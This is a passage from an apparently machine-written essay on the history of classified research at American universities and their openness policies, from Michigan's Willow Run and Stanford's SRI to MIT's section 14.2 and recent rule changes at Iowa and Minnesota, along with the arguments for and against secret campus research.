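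Around 1970 the university agreed to hand the Willow Run laboratories to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization, but a change in tax law ended the deal. The state legislature then guaranteed a $2 million loan to carry Willow Run through its first year of independence (Vartabedian, 1972, *State Funds Granted*). By January 1973 it was operating as an independent nonprofit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM), still under its old director, William Brown.

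The university gave the laboratories generous terms when they separated. Vartabedian (1973), in *Classified research*, found that it had given ERIM about 1,500 pieces of equipment bought with university funds, valued at $580,000, and 4,500 more bought with federal money. Three of ERIM's seven directors had ties to the university. Six employees, including Brown, received adjunct professorships, and ERIM expected to hire about 24 professors and 30 graduate students as consultants over the next year. Brown had looked forward to independence partly because university committees would no longer review his projects.

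Michigan kept its purpose rule, the "kill-maim" clause, until 1987. A year earlier, a faculty committee had proposed a policy that would have eliminated nearly all classified research on campus. According to The Michigan Daily (1986), David Hollinger, a historian on the committee, argued that the university would then no longer need the clause because it would have nothing left to apply to. The Regents removed the clause but did not adopt a strict secrecy rule in exchange. Under the policy described by Lincoln (1987), the university "normally" refused unreasonable limits on publication, but it could accept a classified grant whose purpose was clearly in the public interest. The Regents also abolished the central review of classified projects.

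The rush of secret contracts that some professors expected did not come. Michigan had two classified projects in 1987, worth less than $500,000 out of a research budget of $182 million. Hu (2019) reports in *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* that the university lost its facility clearance in 2011, when the last projects that needed one ended. For most of those years, the supply of classified contracts and professors' interest in them seem to have mattered more than the exact wording of the rule.

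### Stanford

Michigan did most of its secret research at an old airfield, but Stanford did much of its own on campus, in the Stanford Electronics Laboratories. In 1966, under pressure from students and professors, administrators admitted that the laboratories had been studying electronic surveillance for the CIA for eight years and also had classified contracts with the armed forces. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that nearly all the laboratories' faculty and a third of their students had security clearances. Defenders of the secret research appealed to professors' academic freedom, and in 1967 a faculty committee largely endorsed the existing arrangements.

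Students were more concerned about the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that the university had founded in 1946 to help industry in the region. SRI lost money on commercial work and turned to the military. By 1965 it got 82% of its revenue from government contracts, and more than three quarters of that came from the armed forces. Its projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff, compared with about 1,000 professors at Stanford.

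On April 3, 1969, Stanford's antiwar groups formed a coalition and demanded that the university and SRI end all classified research, as well as any research on chemical warfare or counterinsurgency, classified or not. Six days later, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the campus's classified work took place. They opened a child care center in one room and used the laboratory's print shop to publish exposés of its research. They left after nine days, when Stanford's president threatened to suspend them.

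The occupation pushed the faculty to act faster. Joseph Pettit, the dean of engineering, tried to prevent stricter rules by announcing that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end its existing ones as fast as it could. On April 24 the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus, affecting contracts worth about $2 million.

The trustees still had to decide what to do about SRI. Most members of a committee of professors and students wanted Stanford to let SRI buy itself, on condition that it stay out of chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it to peaceful work, arguing that a sale would change nothing important. SRI's employees had little sympathy for any restrictions.

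On May 13 the trustees voted to divest SRI with no restrictions. They thought special limits would cripple a first-rate research organization, and that absorbing SRI would commit Stanford to contract research on a scale unsuited to a university. Under the terms announced in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue, reaching that total would have taken about 43 years. Stanford thus met the students' demand about secrecy on its own campus, but it gave up the power to restrict what SRI's research was for.

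Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed that autumn, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Six others went into business for themselves. The Pentagon declassified some of the remaining contracts so that Stanford could keep them. Michigan's student newspaper reported in 1971 that officials had declassified some of these contracts without changes, admitting that the secrecy had been rather arbitrary, and had cut the sensitive parts out of others.

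Stanford continued to do military research openly. In 1969–70 a group of students examined about 100 of the university's Pentagon contracts. The professors mostly described their work as fundamental science, while the Pentagon's descriptions of the same projects stressed military uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". A secrecy rule applies the same way whoever is right about what the research is for.

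### Columbia and Cornell

In 1967, Columbia separated from its Electronics Research Laboratories, which worked on radar and missile defense. The laboratories became the Riverside Research Institute, an independent nonprofit that still does defense work. In 1968, students occupied Columbia's buildings, partly to protest the university's membership in the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advised the Pentagon. That organization ended its formal university memberships the same year.

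Cornell owned an aeronautical laboratory in Buffalo, more than a hundred miles from its main campus. In 1968 it agreed to sell the laboratory to EDP Technology for $25 million. Opponents delayed the sale in court, and by the time Cornell won, the buyer could not raise the money. In 1972 Cornell turned the laboratory into a for-profit company, Calspan, which continued the aviation and defense research and also became known for testing car safety.

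### What moved and what the universities lost

The separated laboratories mostly kept the same staff and much the same work, as Draper Laboratory did after leaving MIT. At Willow Run only seven of the 119 professional employees were professors, so few people had to choose between the laboratory and the university. ERIM continued to develop radar and other sensors for the military. It split in 1997, and its commercial half passed through several defense companies, including General Dynamics, according to Wikipedia's *Environmental Research Institute of Michigan*. In 2006 another part became a research institute at a different university, Michigan Tech.

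Stanford is the main exception, because its faculty banned classified research inside ordinary academic departments. The ban led the Pentagon to check whether the work needed to be secret. Some of it stayed after the Pentagon declassified it, some moved to SRI, and some presumably ended. A ban on classified campus research therefore probably changes more than the sale of a laboratory does.

Rohde judges that losing Willow Run did no harm to Michigan's intellectual life. Her evidence is that U.S. News & World Report placed the university fifth in its first college rankings, in 1983. That ranking measured the whole university's reputation eleven years after the loss, so it is weak evidence of how electrical engineering fared in the 1970s or how Michigan would have done had it kept Willow Run.

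Some evidence points the other way. *Military Research*, a mid-1970s article in the Ann Arbor Sun, reported that Michigan's Pentagon funding had fallen from $12 million a year in the mid-1960s to $3.5 million in fiscal 1974. Much of the drop came from Willow Run taking its contracts with it when it left, though the Sun also blamed protests and a longer decline in military spending. Stanford's director of research also said in 1971 that some defense agencies had become hesitant to fund even unclassified work, but that they were beginning to realize they could not do without the best universities.

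The University of Michigan's *Microwaves and Vacuum Tubes to Solid-State Devices*, a history of electrical engineering at the university, calls the 1970s the department's worst decade since the Great Depression. The engineering college lost 24% of its faculty while enrollment grew by 44%. The Radiation Laboratory, which had grown out of Willow Run, was down to 18 researchers by 1974. The history attributes the decline to falling federal support and the university's own cuts, and does not list the separation among the causes.

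Willow Run had also brought Michigan some scientific distinction. In the 1950s Emmett Leith developed a new theory of imaging radar there, based on physical optics, which led him and a colleague, Juris Upatnieks, to the first practical three-dimensional holograms. Dennis Gabor, who won the Nobel Prize for inventing holography and was the person best placed to use Leith's early work, said in his prize lecture that he had not known of it because the radar was classified. Leith kept his professorship after the separation and split his time between the university and ERIM.

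In the long run, Michigan's engineers recovered without much secret research. The electrical engineering department's annual research spending rose from about $2 million in 1975 to nearly $36 million in 1997, and from 1986 it had a large Pentagon-funded center for microelectronics. This recovery fits Rohde's judgment better than the magazine ranking does, although the department still depended partly on military money.

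Rohde adds that closing Willow Run did not make the country more vulnerable. The case cannot really test this claim, because the laboratory never closed. The military could still buy the same research from many of the same people, who now worked a few miles away.

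## What university rules forbid today

The disputes of the 1960s led universities to separate laboratories and adopt written rules, some of which are still in force. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) is the academic senate's resolution of April 1969, in a version from April 2016. The University of Oregon's *Research* (1967), its policy on classified research, goes back to a 1967 faculty vote.

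Each university writes its own rule, so two universities that both refuse classified research may still differ on whether a professor can keep a classified report in her office or whether a student can use one for a thesis.

### What an openness rule has to settle

Some policies concern only government secrets. George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* covers research that requires US security clearances and leaves company secrets to other rules. Stanford University defines secrecy more broadly, whether the secret belongs to an agency or a company. It considers a project secret if it cannot publish every part of the contract, or if an outside sponsor is likely to delay publication for more than 90 days. A project is also secret if it depends so heavily on confidential data that a team member without access could not "participate fully in all of the intellectually significant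 portions of the project".

A contract can itself be secret, even if its results are published. Stanford refuses any contract that would stop it from disclosing the contract's existence, sponsor or general subject. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010) requires that the university be free to publish the names of the sponsor and the lead researcher, the project's title and the amount of money. Purdue University's *Classified Information* (2025) instead forbids staff and students to publicly confirm or imply that the university is involved in a classified contract without written authorization from its security office.

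Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) forbids publication restrictions and any terms "that require sponsor approval of publications". Universities commonly let sponsors read drafts, so a rule like this needs to distinguish reading from approving. The University of Louisville does this in a footnote, under which a sponsor may comment, delay publication briefly (typically for no more than 90 days) and ask the authors to remove confidential information it supplied, without any of this counting as approval. At Stanford University, a company or agency that has supplied confidential information must identify the sentences it thinks would disclose that information, and may not try to block the paper for any other reason.

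A project may break an openness rule if its sponsor excludes some researchers by nationality, even if they can publish everything. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* (2008) lists excluding members of the university as an unacceptable restriction, and adds that foreign faculty, students and scholars "should not be singled out". Sponsors also attach such conditions to unclassified work, so a rule against them can block a project that involves no secrets.

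Whether a professor may consult classified documents without doing classified research is a separate question. George Washington University bans storing or using classified data on any of its campuses. The University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers work with classified information elsewhere if they obtain their own clearances, but any related work on campus must remain open. Stanford University lets some of a project's investigators see information under export or other national security controls if it is peripheral, meaning that their colleagues can do the intellectually important work without it and that publication will not suffer.

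The rules are usually strictest about theses. Stanford will not accept a secret thesis for a degree, and it says a student should not start on a topic if there is "any substantial possibility" that it will lead to one. At George Washington University, no student work done for academic credit may depend on a security clearance. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* requires that a thesis contain only research that can be made public by the final examination, though the graduate dean can make exceptions.

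Many policies also limit what counts toward promotion, which may influence professors as much as the formal bans do. George Washington University judges its faculty only on work whose methods and results are public. Stanford does not consider scholarship unless its whole advisory board can examine it. A young professor at either university could spend years consulting on classified research and have none of it count toward tenure.

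### From refusal to permission

A policy's opening sentence is a poor guide to how strict it is. Northeastern University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison open their rules with the same sentence, which rules out "restrictions on openness or academic freedom" in campus research. Northeastern lets its senior vice provost for research make exceptions, but these must be rare, critically important to the university's mission and of demonstrable benefit to society. At UW–Madison, the vice chancellor for research can accept a classified contract if the research furthers national security, the educational interests of participating students are protected, suitable facilities are available, and the sponsor pays the extra cost of security. An ordinary Pentagon project could meet these conditions much more easily than Northeastern's.

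The exception clauses are therefore a better basis for comparing universities. Stanford's rule is probably the strictest on paper, because it names no officer who can approve a secret project. The dean of research can agree to a long delay in publication, but only if the contract guarantees that the researcher can publish within a defined period. George Washington University's "general policy" is to refuse classified research, but its president can make an exception, on the advice of two other senior officers, when circumstances "strongly warrant" it.

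Iowa State refuses classified projects "except in very rare cases", and the vice president for research, the provost and the president must all approve each exception. MIT leaves the decision to its provost. In practice these rules may differ little from George Washington's, since all three universities require a top administrator's consent for a project.

Other universities set out conditions under which they will take classified work. Arizona State University has five for research on campus that would limit access to a facility, and a project must meet all of them:

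- It needs facilities or people that only Arizona State has.
- It is clearly "a critical public service at a time of local, state, or national emergency".
- No student works on it toward a degree.
- It plays no part in decisions on hiring, tenure, promotion or merit pay.
- Other researchers keep adequate access to the facilities they use, and the sponsor pays for any equipment or building work that is only for the classified project.

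A committee of five professors reviews each proposal. A management group that includes the university's president and a member of the state board of regents must then certify that the proposal meets the conditions. The second condition alone would exclude most research in ordinary times, so the policy allows less on campus than some universities' bans do. But it applies only to the campus, which it defines as the places used for education and for research involving students.

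Louisville's conditions are easier to meet. The university generally declines classified contracts, but it can accept one if the research has academic merit, the restrictions do not hurt anyone's chances of promotion, and either the secret results are a small part of the whole or the sponsor allows unclassified reports. Students may not use the work for their courses or theses. Louisville also bars programs whose sole or primary purpose is to destroy human life or maliciously incapacitate people, a rule much like the one Michigan dropped in 1987.

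A few universities allow classified work and are equipped for it. Purdue has classified facilities and a security office that must approve any classified activity. Colorado State University holds a facility clearance and finds researchers secure space on campus case by case. At Montana State University, a security officer reviews classified proposals before the university accepts funding.

A university can hold a facility clearance and still keep classified research off its campus. The University of New Mexico has clearances from both the Defense Department and the Energy Department, and its *Classified Research Policy* (2026) recognizes a professor's right to choose classified research. But such research "is never conducted on UNM Property". Professors and students do it at government agencies' facilities, and they may not use classified data in a publication, course or thesis.

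| University | Who can approve classified research on campus | Can a thesis depend on classified material? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Nobody named | No |
| Northeastern University | Senior vice provost for research | No separate rule |
| George Washington University | President | No |
| MIT | Provost | Only with the provost's approval |
| Iowa State University | Vice president for research, provost and president together | Only with the graduate dean's approval |
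| Arizona State University | Management group, after faculty review | No |
| University of Louisville | Executive vice president for research, or the provost if the dean disagrees | No |
| UW–Madison | Vice chancellor for research | Only with the provost's approval |
| University of New Mexico | Nobody; the work takes place elsewhere | No |

A written rule that allows exceptions can still amount to a ban if the exceptions are rarely used. According to Wisconsin's January 2015 policy, the university lacks the secure facilities and cleared staff to run classified research on campus. Until it acquires them, such work has to go to an off-campus site, even if the vice chancellor supports it.

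### MIT's section 14.2

MIT's rule took 45 years to reach roughly its present form. Chan and colleagues reprint the successive versions in their 2002 report. The 1945 edition of MIT's policies allowed contracts with publication restrictions only for "exceptional and important reasons". By 1961 MIT was calling classified contracts contrary to a basic objective of any educational institution, though it accepted that there were compelling reasons to sign them. The 1966 edition limited them to the most exceptional circumstances but exempted the work of the Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories.

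Under section 14.2 of MIT's *Policies and Procedures*, "Open Research and Free Interchange of Information", MIT does not, as a general policy, undertake classified research on campus, or research whose results need a sponsor's permission before publication. It also does not single out foreign faculty, students and scholars for restrictions once they are at MIT. MIT made the provost responsible for exceptions in 1975, two years after the Draper Laboratory became independent, and added two strict tests in 1990.

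MIT's provost must approve any campus project that involves classified methods, results or funding sources, or any other restriction on publication or access. The provost first consults a faculty committee and must tell it about every approval. The subject has to be "crucially important to MIT's educational mission", and the exception has to be "demonstrably necessary for the national good". If a project fails either test, MIT declines or discontinues it and may suggest doing it off campus. The provost must also approve any thesis that would require a clearance or a security review.

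No provost approved an exception between 1975 and 2002. The rule is worded less strictly than a ban, but it had the same effect for those 27 years. Chan and colleagues do not report how many professors asked for an exception, and there may have been few requests because MIT could do classified work at Lincoln Laboratory. When MIT set up the committee, MIT News described the policy as keeping classified research off the main campus and at Lincoln as far as possible.

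The committee wanted to go further and recommended that MIT do no classified research on campus, that no student need a clearance for thesis research, and that nobody write a thesis in an area that requires classified material. It also advised against allowing the mere use of classified documents on campus, which Section 14.2 did not cover. It wanted MIT to be able to say "unequivocally" that it kept no such documents there.

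At the same time, the committee wanted to make secret work off campus easier. Because MIT managed Lincoln, 15 people on the main campus had to hold clearances for their MIT roles in 2002, but these were only senior officers and members of the Corporation's executive committee. The committee estimated that as many as 75 professors had clearances through other bodies, such as the Energy Department and the Air Force. Getting a clearance could take 18 months, which was too long if the government suddenly needed a professor's help. The committee therefore recommended that MIT hold clearances for professors who needed them and give those professors access to classified material at Lincoln or Draper.

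The committee accepted formal classification at Lincoln, where everyone knew the obligations, but it was stricter about information on campus that officials called "sensitive" without classifying it. Contracting officers were increasingly asking MIT to let them check results for sensitive information before publication. Nobody had defined the term, so a professor who agreed could not know what she had promised. MIT had refused every such request, and the committee recommended that it keep doing so. It also advised MIT not to keep any document on campus marked "sensitive" or "no foreign nationals", and not to close any course or seminar to particular students.

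The committee recommended that MIT write explicit standards against informal agreements with sponsors about who would work on a project or who would see the results first. Some professors had felt pressure to make these agreements, which contract offices cannot catch because they are not in the contract. The committee also proposed an emergency exception that would let the government use MIT's specialized equipment and experts for a short, fixed time, for example to analyze biological material after an attack.

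The committee admitted that it could not define "campus" for all time. It used the word to mean the buildings where students learn and do research, except for any that the provost specifically excludes. It left out Lincoln Laboratory because Lincoln does classified work and controls who enters. A future provost could use the same definition to exempt a new secret laboratory from the rule, and the committee thought MIT might one day need one for biology.

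MIT's manual still contains section 14.2 under the same title, according to the contents list in *Research Policies and Public and Private Support*. Under *Research Policy and Research Support*, last updated in May 2024, MIT rejects contract clauses that would damage the research environment except in "those rare instances" that section 14.2 allows. MIT evidently still allows for exceptions, although the 2002 committee wanted none for classified research. The 2026 entries in MIT's *Update History* concern matters such as background checks and a new rank of lecturer, not open research.

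### Changes since 2023

The University of Iowa made one of the clearest recent changes when it replaced its ban on classified research with an approval process, in revisions that took effect in July 2023 and July 2024. Its *Principles Governing Access to Research Information* (1984) used to forbid anyone to use university facilities for "secret research", which included anything the government had classified. The vice president for research can now accept a classified project if facilities are available and the sponsor contributes to the cost of security.

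Iowa also added protections for professors and students. Untenured professors should find out in advance, and in writing, how the university will judge classified work. Students need the provost's permission for a restricted thesis, and their advisers must decide beforehand how to assess work that the rest of the university cannot read.

The University of Minnesota kept its policy on openness but changed the procedure for exceptions. According to the University of Minnesota's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2024), Pamela Webb, an associate vice president, told a faculty senate committee in September 2024 that the Regents' policy, which already allowed restrictions for "compelling reasons", needed no change. Her colleague Pat Briscoe said that requests for exceptions had increased considerably over the past decade, particularly because the Energy Department and other agencies were imposing more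 restrictions.

Until July 2025, a subcommittee of the university senate reviewed every request before the vice president for research decided. A three-tier system then replaced this process, according to the Minnesota Daily, the student newspaper. An associate vice president can approve a low-risk project alone, including one that excludes people from particular countries of concern. The vice president can approve a medium-risk project, which might exclude anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. Only high-risk projects, which flatly prohibit publication or the participation of people from outside the United States, still go to the full committee.

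The University of Minnesota approved at most one restricted project a year from 2010 to 2019, and about five a year from 2020 to November 2025. The newspaper reported that "secret research" had skyrocketed, but five projects a year is still few for a big research university. "Secret" is also too strong for some of them, since a project that excludes certain foreign students may still publish all its results. The increase began five years before the new procedure, so the procedure cannot have caused it. More likely, the university changed its rule because requests were already rising.

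University officials also wanted more defense money. In 2023 a task force was planning a national security research institute, but the university later canceled the launch. The task force reported that the reviewing committee might lack the expertise to judge such work, and that the slow, uncertain process discouraged professors from applying. It acknowledged that restricted research could limit what graduate students put in their theses and leave foreign students with fewer opportunities.

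Minnesota had changed an inconvenient rule before. Richard McGehee, who chaired its mathematics department, told the Daily that in 1990 he refused to sign a proposal for a joint center with the Army because it broke the policy against secret research. He said the university then held an emergency meeting and dropped the requirement for his signature, and he resigned as chair.

In September 2025, Purdue issued its first policy on classified work as a whole, although it had had a standard for classified computing since 2018. The policy mainly covers how to handle classified information. It contains no test of whether a project suits a university and no rule about theses, and it gives the security office the role that a faculty committee has at Arizona State.

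Stanford's faculty senate also voted on research policy in February 2025, but it left the openness rule unchanged. Stanford reported that the senators changed who may lead a sponsored project and required professors who consult to document that their outside clients have received a summary of the professors' continuing duties to Stanford. Stanford's *Recent Policy Updates*, which covers September 2025 to September 2026, includes new rules on drones, research misconduct and tuition, but none on openness.

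Arizona State revised its policy on March 1, 2026, and New Mexico's current version took effect on May 26. Neither published text shows what changed. Arizona State still allows classified research on campus only in an emergency, and New Mexico still requires it to be done off campus. New Mexico's faculty first approved a policy in 1973.

Iowa and Minnesota have made restricted work easier to approve, and Purdue has written rules for work it already did. All three are public universities in the Midwest, and their changes do not amount to a national trend. Stanford and MIT, where the fights over secret research were among the fiercest, have left their rules in place. The increasing federal restrictions that Minnesota's officials described also affect other universities, so more may follow, probably by changing who approves exceptions before they change the principle.

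### What the rules leave free

Openness rules apply mainly to what a university does as an institution, so its professors can often do secret work as individuals. George Washington University encourages them to do so if they think it serves the public. Professors there must get their clearances from an agency or another organization, follow the rules on conflicts of interest and avoid any appearance that the university is taking part. They must also disclose the work in general terms, and failing to do so is a violation. Students may also take part in classified research as individuals, as long as they do it elsewhere and get no academic credit.

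Arizona State and Iowa also exempt private consulting, though Iowa bars consultants from receiving or storing classified papers on university property. Chan and colleagues wanted MIT's professors to tell their department heads and the provost when they start classified work off campus, not just in an annual report, because the work could take them away from their students for a time.

Universities widely accept short publication delays for patents. In most countries an inventor who describes an invention in public can no longer patent it, so sponsors want to see a paper before it is published. In 2002 MIT gave companies up to 90 days to look for patentable ideas or their own confidential information, and could add another 30. Montana State's normal procedures allow 60 days for review and 60 more for patents. Stanford usually allows up to 90 days, but for clinical trials at several hospitals,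 where a joint committee decides on publication, it allows up to two years after the research ends.

MIT was less flexible about what companies could ask of students. It did not accept projects that required students to see a company's confidential information, and it did not let students sign individual nondisclosure agreements as part of a research program. A sponsor could, however, delay a student's paper for three months.

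Researchers are also free to hold back their own findings. Arizona State's policy does not prohibit restrictions that researchers impose on themselves because of their profession's ethics. George Washington University suggests that researchers consider delaying publication if enemies of the United States could exploit their methods or results. It also warns that the government can later classify the results of unclassified federal research. According to Chan and colleagues, this had happened to MIT professors and had affected students' theses, though only in extraordinary cases.

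A university's policy cannot override the law, so Iowa's policy states that complying with export controls does not conflict with its limits on restricted research. The same applies to controlled unclassified information, provided that researchers can freely publish the rest of their results.

MIT faced the problem in 2002 over select agents, the dangerous germs and toxins that the government regulates as potential weapons. The USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, made it a crime for "restricted persons" to possess or transport them. The category included certain foreign nationals, as well as Americans with particular criminal charges or convictions, a dishonorable discharge, illegal drug use or a history of mental illness. Under MIT's rule, foreign students should not face special restrictions on research, but the law now required such restrictions. As with nuclear secrets,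 MIT could not avoid the requirement by turning down a contract.

MIT complied and gave the faculty and staff who worked with these agents a form to help them determine whether they could legally continue. Chan and colleagues accepted the health and safety rules but judged the limits on personnel inconsistent with MIT's principles. Few of MIT's laboratories were affected at the time. The committee expected the list of agents to grow and warned that bills then in Congress could require locked laboratories and checks on staff, which would create problems much like those of classified research.

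The committee suggested that new contracts for work under these restrictions might carry an end date, and that MIT might at some point "rightfully decide" to stop doing such research on campus. Iowa has since resolved the same conflict in favor of the research. Under its revised policy, following the select agent rules is compatible with the university's commitment to openness, so a laboratory there can exclude the people the law bars and continue its work.

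## The arguments for and against keeping secret research off campus

Universities that refuse secret research give several reasons, and each would justify a somewhat different rule. Chan and colleagues argue mainly that secret research harms education and science in their 2002 report on MIT's policy. Critics of military research add that sponsors steer what professors study, and that a university shares responsibility for what others do with its work.

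### Harm to education

The argument from education has three premises:

1. A university exists mainly to teach students and to do research with them.
2. Classified research on campus would cut people off from their colleagues' work, endanger theses and hide work from the committees that judge it.
3. The university can serve the country in other ways that do less damage.

It follows that the university should keep classified research off campus.

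Chan and colleagues support the second premise with several practical consequences. Separate laboratories, offices and computers for classified projects would shut out foreign students and others without clearances, creating "two separate classes of individuals" on campus. MIT would need a second management hierarchy for the secret work, and department heads would need clearances to judge its quality. Promotion committees would have trouble assessing a professor whose best work they could not read.

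These were mostly predictions, since MIT had no classified research on campus in 2002. Stanford had a lot of it in 1966, when a faculty committee began a year-long survey of the research. According to Leslie, the committee found little evidence that security restrictions had eroded academic values. It also defended letting students take part, and called anything less "a most objectionable form of paternalism", because professors would be imposing on students a priority that the professors would not accept for themselves.

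The Stanford finding is evidence against the argument, but the professors who knew the work best mostly had clearances, so they were the least likely to run into its barriers. Students are also less free than professors to turn a project down. They depend on an adviser for a topic and often for money, and they may not see the harm until they apply for jobs with a thesis they can't share. Most foreign students would be excluded from the work because they couldn't get clearances.

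A more serious objection is that a university could ban the harmful practices and still allow some of the research. Roberts proposed this in 2005, when he was Kansas's vice provost for research and had worked on national security projects for 20 years. He would prohibit classified theses, heavily guarded buildings, contracts that are themselves secret, and anything that delays a student's degree. Within those rules, a faculty committee and the university's senior research officer could recommend an occasional exception for a project with publication limits. His example is a large aerospace group with many open grants. Its students could write their theses on the open work, while the classified project gave them contacts with employers and perhaps led to more open papers on the underlying science.

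The best reply is that secret research also harms people who never joined the project. Chan and colleagues point out that an unclassified paper often needs a security review if one of its authors also does classified research. They also thought that if professors did secret work, students doing open research in the same area would be more likely to have their theses classified, either partway through or once finished. Roberts's rules could not fully prevent this, because the government decides what to classify. However, the committee gave no figures, and such cases had been rare at MIT.

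Moving secret research off campus does not entirely free campus research from government review. Lincoln Laboratory's contract required the lab to get government approval before releasing any information, classified or not. A professor on campus who worked with Lincoln's staff could therefore face a Pentagon review of her own papers, even if Lincoln had not paid for her research.

### Results that others cannot check

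The scientific argument against keeping research secret is that a result becomes established knowledge only after other researchers have tried to repeat or refute it, and they need to know the method to do that. Secret research hides its method from almost everyone, so it does not produce established knowledge, and producing that knowledge is a large part of a university's purpose.

Chan and colleagues write that results published without their methods "do not in fact constitute science". *Research Universities in the New Security Environment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that open communication protects against fraud and sloppy work.

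One objection is that secret research has its own system of checking. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how the US national laboratories built a "classified community" during the Cold War, with secret conferences, publications and committees. The classified world was large. Galison, in *Removing Knowledge*, reports that historically valuable classified documents at least 25 years old run to about 1.6 billion pages, and he calls these a relatively small part of the classified record. Secret work also faces practical tests, such as whether a bomb or a radar works.

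The X-ray laser program, which Hoke describes in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*, shows both the strength and the limits of this internal checking. In December 1983, Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, tested a device called Excalibur underground. The physicist Edward Teller told the White House that the program was making great progress. Physicists at Los Alamos, who also had clearances, then realized that part of the measuring equipment could have produced the bright signal in the test. But Livermore's management stopped the lab's head of weapons research from sending officials a correction of Teller's claims, and outside physicists could not examine the data.

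Another objection, from Roberts, is that classified work does not always prevent useful publication. A medical researcher publishes general findings without the patients' names, and an aerospace engineer might likewise publish a theory of airflow without the wingspan of a particular military airplane. This is a good reply when others can check the theory without the secret detail, but not when the secret is the method itself.

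The argument from science also gives universities a reason to stay involved in secret research. Chan and colleagues warn that classified programs can get worse over time without rigorous scrutiny from qualified outsiders, and some of the best-qualified outsiders are professors. The National Academies' *Collaboration in National Security and Classified Research* similarly says that working with academics helps the nuclear weapons laboratories keep their standards high. If secret research is less reliable because too few people can check it, withdrawing every professor would make it even less reliable. The argument is a good reason not to award doctorates for secret results, but a weaker one for professors to avoid secret work altogether.

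### How sponsors draw researchers toward their needs

Critics of military research also worry that sponsors influence what professors study. Researchers need money, so a sponsor with far more of it than anyone else can draw them toward its own problems. The critics argue that universities should choose research subjects for their scientific interest or public benefit, and should therefore refuse sponsors with this much influence.

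This can happen without any orders, through what is called "painting projects blue." A professor describes her own idea in terms of a military need, and the sponsor pays. Rohde shows that psychologists and psychiatrists at Michigan were already studying motivation, performance under stress and how groups solve problems. To win grants from the battlefield surveillance contract, they presented these as questions about surveillance systems. The committee in charge explained that the research was relevant because people who handle surveillance data often become overloaded.

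Changing only the description of research to win a grant would be fairly harmless, but Rohde argues that military funding shifted whole fields. The historian Paul Edwards, whom she quotes, calls grant writing "a kind of make-believe" but also says that military grants turned scientists toward general problem areas without having to direct their work in detail. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission provided 96% of federal research money for the physical sciences and engineering on campuses. By the mid-1960s three quarters of new physics PhDs specialized in nuclear or solid-state physics, the best-funded fields, and some physicists looked down on cosmology as not "real physics". These figures fit Rohde's argument but do not prove it, because nuclear and solid-state physics were also producing important discoveries and industrial jobs.

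A ban on secret research would not prevent this effect, whatever its size, because the influence comes from the money. MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory got 81% of its support from the Defense Department in 1991, although the campus had no classified research, according to MIT News' *'Openness' Needed in MIT Research*. The faculty committee that reported this figure concluded that "all sponsored research reflects the agenda of the sponsor". It wanted MIT to build up its own funds for projects that no agency would support, and to tell graduate assistants in their appointment letters who was paying for their research and why.

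Secrecy can still make a sponsor's influence worse, because colleagues cannot object to a change of direction they do not know about. It can also keep results from people with other uses for them. Willow Run's remote sensing could have detected oil spills, deforestation and disease in corn. According to Rohde, the laboratory's military sponsors stopped its experts from sharing the technology with Michigan's environmental scientists.

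Michigan also tried the other remedy, which was to fund research from other sources. In 1948 students, alumni and the Regents started the Phoenix Project, a war memorial that funded research on peaceful uses of the atom. The project refused federal funding and had raised more than $7.4 million in gifts by 1955. Engineers from many countries trained at its unclassified reactor, and its grants supported the bubble chamber, a particle detector that later won its inventor a Nobel Prize. The project did more to keep research independent than a ban on secret research could have, but few universities can raise that much for every expensive field.

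### Responsibility for how others use the work

The moral argument is that people share responsibility for the foreseeable uses of their work. Some military research has foreseeable uses that many members of a university think wrong, and secrecy keeps them from finding out or objecting. On this view, the university should refuse to take part. During the Vietnam War, *Scholars and Secrecy* quoted Gabriel Kolko, a historian who fought two secret projects on chemical and biological warfare at the University of Pennsylvania. He said a university should be "an open community of scholars devoted to advancing knowledge".

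A laboratory director at Willow Run rejected the first premise. Rohde reports that he told Michigan's student newspaper, "What the defense department does with their work is their business." That is hard to accept because the laboratory sent staff to Vietnam. But responsibility does weaken with distance, and a mathematician bears little responsibility for a missile that uses their theorem thirty years later.

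A better objection is that the argument is about the purpose of research, and secrecy is a poor guide to purpose. Michigan recognized this by having separate rules for each. Anyone who takes responsibility for the consequences of research also has to consider the consequences of refusing it. If a university turns down a classified test that would have shown an AI model to be dangerous, it bears some responsibility for the undetected danger.

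Secrecy makes it much harder to hold anyone to account. Michigan's president, Harlan Hatcher, told the public that a $10 million observatory in Hawaii, built to track ballistic missiles, would study "space vehicles in flight". Researchers at Willow Run treated its peaceful uses as a running joke. The university's planned computing center with Los Alamos raises the same problem. Los Alamos would occupy 85% of the space, mostly for nuclear weapons research, and Rohde writes that university officials admit they will most likely not know what happens there. A university has no good way to decide whether to take responsibility for a project if it cannot find out what the project does.

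### The freedom to choose classified work

Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering school and served as its provost, gave the best-known defense of secret research on campus in 1966. Protesters said that classified contracts violated academic freedom. Terman and William Rambo, a leader of the electronics laboratories, answered that academic freedom also covers professors who want to do classified work. Rambo added that the secrecy was exaggerated. He said that most of the building where the classified work took place was open to everyone and that its elderly guard carried no gun.

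Terman had a point about academic freedom. The *1940 Statement of Principles* from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". A professor who wants a classified contract can cite the freedom to do research, though a critic can reply that the same phrase also covers publication.

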